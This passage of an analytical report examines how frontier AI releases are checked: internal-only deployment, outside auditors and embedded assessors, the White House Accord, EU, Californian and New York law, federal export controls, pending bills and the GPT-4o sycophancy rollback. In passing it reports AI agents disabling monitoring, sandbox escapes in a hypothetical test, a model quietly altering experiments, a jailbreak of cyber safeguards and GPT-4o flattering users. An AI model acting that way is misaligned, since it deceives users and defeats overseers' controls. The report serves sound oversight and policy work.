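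Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle option of giving outsiders restricted access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Exame points out that neither company committed to a general halt in its reply. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol a week earlier.

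There is a reasonable case for internal-only use. Without access to the model, the public can't jailbreak it, and the developer can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than a billion users. The world may still get some of the benefits, for example if researchers use the unreleased model to help prove new mathematical results.

Internal release still exposes the developer to risk. Researchers often use versions without the public safeguards, and a malicious employee or an intruder could misuse those versions, as Transformer notes. Models also write much of the code that developers use to build and monitor later models. A model that quietly altered experiments could affect every later model, and researchers might struggle to notice because nobody knows the correct results in advance.

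Outsiders may learn of a problem late or never. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical success. A public release lets independent researchers find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

Whether internal-only use makes sense depends largely on why the model is unsafe to release. Keeping it inside the company removes most of the danger if the main concern is public misuse, but much less if the developer can't reliably control the model, because staff would be giving it access to the company's code, infrastructure and research. The employees' reported worries are mostly about control. A model that raises such worries should go back to the research stage, with no live internet access and no part in training its successor, unless the developer can show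 that its controls work.

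## Checks by auditors and outside evaluators

Outsiders can't judge how a developer handles an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. What they learn depends on whether they are asked to test the model, audit whether staff followed the developer's rules, or review whether the release decision was sound. A model can pass every outside test even if the decision owner never read the dissent report, and an audit can find that staff followed every rule even if they approved the release because of a bad argument.

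### What each kind of check needs

The table applies the three kinds of check to the hypothetical coding agent from the earlier sections.

| Check | Question | Access needed | Possible adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | How do the model and its safeguards behave? | The frozen release candidate, a version without safeguards, the model's reasoning and enough computing power | The agent escapes its sandbox in 3 of 600 attacks |
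| Process audit | Did staff do what the rules require? | Dated approvals, server logs, internal messages, and staff whom the auditor picks | The decision owner signed two days before the dissent arrived |
| Decision review | Did the evidence justify the decision? | The full safety case, the dissent, the raw results behind both, and time with the people who wrote them | The estimate of data losses relies on a monitor that nobody tested on overnight tasks |

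Testing is the most familiar outside check. OpenAI has let outside teams evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outsiders can also test a developer's controls. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things the builders miss.

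A process auditor mainly needs records and must be the one who chooses which to read. Suppose 5% of a developer's internal jobs ran without the required approval. An auditor who picks 60 jobs at random from a complete list has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer picks the 60, a clean result is very little evidence that the other jobs were approved.

In one decision review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. The risk could still have been low, but the report gave readers too little reason to believe that it was.

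### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies endorsed a system that combines internal and outside checks. IANS reported that Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Accord describes four layers:

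- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

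For the coding agent, engineers would switch on the monitor, and the internal team would compare the tasks run each day with those the monitor read. The external auditor would repeat that comparison on nights it chose itself. If it found unmonitored tasks, the board committee would ask why the internal team had missed them.

This design resembles the older "three lines" model of risk management. In that model, the managers who run an activity own its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors who are independent of management check the work of both. The board oversees all three, and external auditors stand outside them. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which publishes the model, issued guidance in September 2026 on using it for new kinds of risk, according to Prickett (2026), in *IIA publishes guidance on how the Three Lines Model and ERM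 can…*

The Accord has one internal checking team, while the older model has two. Its wording appears to allow either a compliance group that helped design the controls and reports to the head of research, or an audit group that reports to the board. The audit group is a much better choice because researchers could not cut the budget of the people checking them. A developer that can afford only one team should have it report to the board committee.

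The Accord does not define an independent auditor, set testing methods or require companies to publish the results, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The government does not select or approve auditors, so companies can presumably choose their own. There are no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The Accord also does not specify what the board committee should do about a serious problem.

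Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only about meeting regularly to discuss standards. The Accord also describes the companies as committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them, but nobody can enforce that commitment.

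Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the warning is still correct. A developer's statement that it follows the Accord is not very informative until the developer names its auditor and describes the auditor's scope and access.

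### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. These "embedded" assessors work inside the company for a period with access to internal systems. thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
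| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, with training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results, safety case documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal about problems in training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

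METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. It also hopes to assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but the two have not yet agreed on the scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform release decisions, which would make it the part of the programme most relevant to a deployment gate.

The assessors' rights to publish differ. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

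Apollo's terms also cover what employees say. If an engineer mentions that nobody read the monitor's alerts for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is the closest thing to a dispute process in the terms Apollo describes, though it only tells readers that the two sides disagree and doesn't settle who is right.

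### The promise of employee-level access

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers say OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

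Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) thezvi objects that none of the programme's four assessments audits whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said it gives deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

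The critics are right about the promise, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without permission. The limit on interviews is probably the most damaging restriction. Suppose 5 of 100 researchers know about a problem. An assessor who interviews 15 of the 100 at random has a 56% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 15, the chance could be zero. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also say that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, so even approved employees may be cautious about what they say.

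Security justifies some limits on assessors' access. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But this risk better justifies making assessors work on the developer's own computers than choosing whom they may interview.

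More access would also be less useful if assessors had too little time to use it. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often wrong or overconfident.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic, where it spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's description, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training and computing data, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

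METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

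METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check that evidence. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

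The argument for allowing redactions is stronger here than for most safety findings, because a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do so. But an unlimited right to redact could also let a developer hide a finding that was merely embarrassing. Anthropic gave access to a large amount of data, while Apollo negotiated a better rule on redactions with OpenAI.

In a separate review published the same day, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In August, Anthropic thought that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The headline figures don't show how large the understatement was, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, not with what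 it would be without AI. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. METR's data also included models that Anthropic finished after August.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress can take Anthropic over its threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had already been planning its own analysis, so METR's report may not have caused this decision, but METR had put an independent estimate on record before Anthropic announced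 its conclusion.

### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so the company seems to seek more outside review than the policy requires.

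The mandatory rule has a gap because a developer can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. The report still relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had only summarised. A better rule would require a review whenever an important conclusion depends on evidence the public can't see.

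These reviews also arrive too late to be a condition for release. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report. The reviews can improve the next report, but a developer that wants an outside opinion before a release has to allow time for one during testing.

### Terms to agree before the work starts

The contract should start the evaluator's time when its access works, not at signing. If the logs arrive a week late, the evaluator gets another week and the developer holds the release. A model test might fit into the developer's own testing period, while a process audit can start earlier because many of the records exist before the release candidate does.

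The access terms should name the systems the evaluator can use and let the evaluator choose records and interviewees from complete lists. The developer can reasonably insist on confidentiality. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels and limits the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. If the developer refuses a request for access, the evaluator should be free to report the refusal.

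The contract should list the acceptable reasons for redacting the published version, such as security or trade secrets, and give the developer perhaps ten business days to request a redaction. The evaluator should be allowed to say what kind of evidence is missing and how much its conclusion depends on that evidence. The board committee should always receive the full version. Both sides could choose a neutral reader in advance to settle disputes about whether a redaction is justified.

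Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid completely. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it evaluates and needs them to invite it back. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they begin, and questions the objectivity of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. If the developer pays, it should pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result.

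The contract also has to specify what happens if the evaluator objects. METR told Anthropic in May that its February report did not support its conclusion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the same "low" rating for automated research, although it describes the rating as less confident. The published arrangements for OpenAI's assessors do not appear to let them hold a release either.

An outright veto would let the evaluator make a decision for which it isn't accountable, and it would give developers a strong reason to hire lenient evaluators. A temporary hold, like the one suggested for internal challengers, is a reasonable alternative. An adverse finding would go directly to the board committee, and the release would wait until the committee accepted the finding or overruled it with written reasons. The same should happen if the evaluator can't reach a conclusion because it lacked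 time or access. If the developer then replaces the evaluator, it should have to disclose the change and let the old evaluator give its own account.

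## What laws and governments require before release

An outside evaluator can delay a release only if the developer has agreed to allow it. Governments don't need that agreement, but the laws in force in Europe and California leave the release decision to the developer. These laws require the developer to publish or submit its reasoning, and they let officials act if the developer breaks the rules. The United States has no federal statute for approving models, but in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

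### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet that threshold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

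The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way, which CSET expects to involve more paperwork and less legal certainty. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Code requires a decision much like a deployment gate. The developer writes criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, including measurable capability levels and a safety margin for testing errors. It then decides whether the model's risks meet the criteria, and goes ahead only if they do. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. Because each developer writes its own criteria, two companies could reach opposite decisions about similar models and both comply.

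The developer explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it has already sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office doesn't approve the report, and would have no time to do so before release if the report arrived on launch day. The developer's own reviewers may therefore be the only people who read the full argument before the public gets the model.

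The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. Few of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 had clear risk owners, so this requirement could fill a gap. METR (2025) has published a free template for a framework that follows the Code, including a section on responsibility. The Code generally requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one with acceptable risks or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

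Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so developers can't yet tell how much evidence of danger the Commission will want before it orders a recall. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses internally but never puts on the European market.

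### California

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives separate summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. No official has to approve any of these documents.

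Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report. A product engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

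The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The duty to follow the published framework probably matters more than the fine, because it lets the attorney general enforce promises that used to be voluntary, though it also gives developers a reason to make those promises vague.

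California's computing threshold already looks awkward because most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it by Anthropic's own count. If that count includes all the computing the statute covers, such as later reinforcement learning, California may not require transparency reports for those models. Some or all of them could still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

In September 2026, California also began to regulate AI auditors, though it doesn't require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register from 2029. The governor has since brought forward some of the deadlines for carrying out the new laws. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the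 subject of the audit at the audited company. An audit can reduce a developer's legal liability, which may persuade some companies to get one.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments bring the act into line with California's law.

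New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act relies on disclosure instead. According to Davis Polk, frontier developers must file disclosures and report incidents, and large ones must publish a framework and follow it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

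The Act's most unusual feature is the broad power it gives the Department of Financial Services, which will enforce it, to write rules. New York could therefore ask for more detail without passing another law, and the documents a developer already uses to comply with SB 53 may not satisfy New York for long.

### The federal government

The federal position is harder to describe because much of it is secret. On June 2, 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for the government to examine powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities.

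Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. This period comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one. The order specifies no penalty for declining and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

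The administration finalised its AI testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose release is the hardest for a developer to reverse. In early November, the White House refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

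On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already deployed. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how the department required the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

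Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Fable to perform cyber tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other deployed models could already do this, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

Anthropic restored global access to Fable on July 1, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would go only to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private, so other developers can't tell from them what would get a model suspended or restored.

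The order seems to have affected other companies too. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. Two weeks later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now effectively sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

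The argument is convincing for June and July. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its main products within hours can hardly treat a government request as optional. It is less clear whether later releases have needed the same permission, because outsiders can't see the framework or the conversations around it. A developer that receives such a request should at least record who made it and why, as it would for any other objection to a release.

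De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review these models before release. She is concerned with whether the review follows a process, with published thresholds and time limits, or depends on officials' discretion. She points out that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the bit length of encryption, while keeping its testing methods classified. It could do something similar for AI.

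### Bills before Congress

The September White House Accord is voluntary, and by early December Congress had not made outside audits or government reviews compulsory. Several proposals would.

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this House bill would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
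- **The American AI Security Act.** Two House members, one from each party, introduced this bill on November 10. As MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, the NSA would review covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible extension of another 30. Developers would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations, but could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline.
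- **Anthropic's draft bill.** Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that registered outside evaluators would regularly review large developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
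- **The Great American AI Act.** This 269-page bipartisan bill would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, but would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The bill's Republican author has not agreed to the changes. The treatment of state laws could matter as much as the audits, because a freeze on state laws might suspend the Californian and New York rules before anyone knows how well they work.

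Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and some Republicans also want stricter rules. But Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A developer therefore has little reason to plan its next release around any of these bills.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

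California is using the courts as well as new legislation. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

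Bonta claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions.

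OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

If the claims succeed, a developer could be liable for how it tests a model it never releases, and the cost could far exceed SB 53's penalties. The suit also cites OpenAI's own reports of agents that disabled monitoring. Citing them could make developers more reluctant to publish such reports, unless courts and legislators give them some credit for disclosure.

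### Whether a company should decide

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's refusal to release the model but objects that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, so a careful company can lose business to a less careful one. A public authority with a veto would apply the same rule to both companies and could use classified information about threats. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such an authority.

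Critics of licensing worry that it would be slow. A 60-day review would have taken up much of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although the government could do some of the review while the developer ran its own tests. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits on American releases could help Chinese competitors. Allowing a model's release when the government misses a deadline would prevent endless delay, but it could reward a developer for submitting a complicated case to an understaffed agency. The drug studies suggest that the deadline would also put pressure on reviewers.

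An authority could also abuse its power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving new models to its own party before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Neither is known to have happened, but when the US administration shut off Fable, it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the dispute was more of a reason for the decision than the model was. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

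Licensing may also favour large companies. If a review cost $10 million in staff time and delay, that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $100 million. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic proposes, removes this disadvantage but lets a small company release a dangerous model without review. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it acknowledged that smaller developers may eventually pose catastrophic risks too.

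The Fable episode is better evidence against secret discretion than against a public veto. The Atlantic Council proposes published criteria and limits on emergency suspensions, which would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. With a right of appeal to a court, these measures would address much of the worry about political abuse. An authority confined to emergencies would also delay far fewer releases than one that had to approve every model.

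Such an authority would need more expertise than the American government now has in CAISI, its civilian testing centre, which was recently renamed CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An agency that size would have to rely heavily on developers' disclosures, and the Atlantic Council warns that developers may disclose less if doing so can trigger enforcement.

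### The regimes compared

| Regime | What must exist by release | Who sees it | Who can refuse | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code for signatories | Framework, decision that the risks are acceptable, and model report (or an interim one) | AI Office | The developer; the Commission can later restrict or recall the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
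| California's SB 53 | Transparency report; large developers also need a published framework | The public; the Office of Emergency Services sees summaries of internal risks | Only the developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Disclosures and transparency report; large developers also need a published framework | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Only the developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
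| Federal voluntary framework | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days' government access before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | Only the developer, according to the order | No penalty in the order |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | No published standard for releasing a model | The Commerce Department, through private negotiations | The Commerce Department, in practice | Civil or criminal penalties under export law |

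## Release decisions examined

Outsiders usually have to judge a release from what the developer publishes and what journalists and outside testers add. They can learn most of what they need from eight questions.

1. Did the developer set the criteria before it saw the results? A dated document with pass marks is the best evidence.
2. Was the released version the one tested? Later changes to the model, its filters or its instructions all count.
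3. Did the developer state how long testing took?
4. Who decided? The answer should be a person or a named body, since "the company" could mean anybody.
5. Did anyone object, and did the decision owner answer the objection?
6. Did outsiders review the model, the process or the decision?
7. What conditions applied, such as limits on users or a plan for withdrawal?
8. Was the safety report public by the day people could first use the model?

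An answer is "shown" if public documents establish it in enough detail to check, "partly shown" if they cover some of it, and "not shown" if they leave it open.

"Not shown" is a weak criticism by itself, because a developer can follow a sound process without publishing it. Suppose half of all releases have a sound process, and developers publish their answers to dissent in 20% of those cases and 5% of the others. If a developer doesn't publish its answers, the chance that its process was sound falls only from 50% to 46%. If publication were normal, with rates of 95% and 50%, the chance would fall to 9%.

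Adding up the marks would also be misleading, because a failed release can leave a better record than a successful one. Developers often explain a decision most fully after it has gone badly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

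OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the launch. The company ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no test for it in the release process. It launched the model based on the test results and user data, despite the staff's impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

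The user test was poorly suited to detecting this fault. Training for the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Since people often like being agreed with, a model that had learned to flatter them would tend to do well on both. Testing more users would have left this bias in place and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked good separately, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

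OpenAI then announced changes to its process:

- Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems could now block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases.
- It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
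- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this one.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

The commitment to act on qualitative evidence is probably the most valuable change and the hardest to check, since a launch that OpenAI stops on a tester's hunch may leave no public trace. It also needs a limit, because testers will often feel that a new model is slightly off, and a company that blocked every such release would ship very little. The company could instead give the tester a few days to turn the doubt into a test. Here, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for 50 conversations in which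 the model had bothered them, then compared the old and new versions on them. That might well have exposed the flattery before the launch.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

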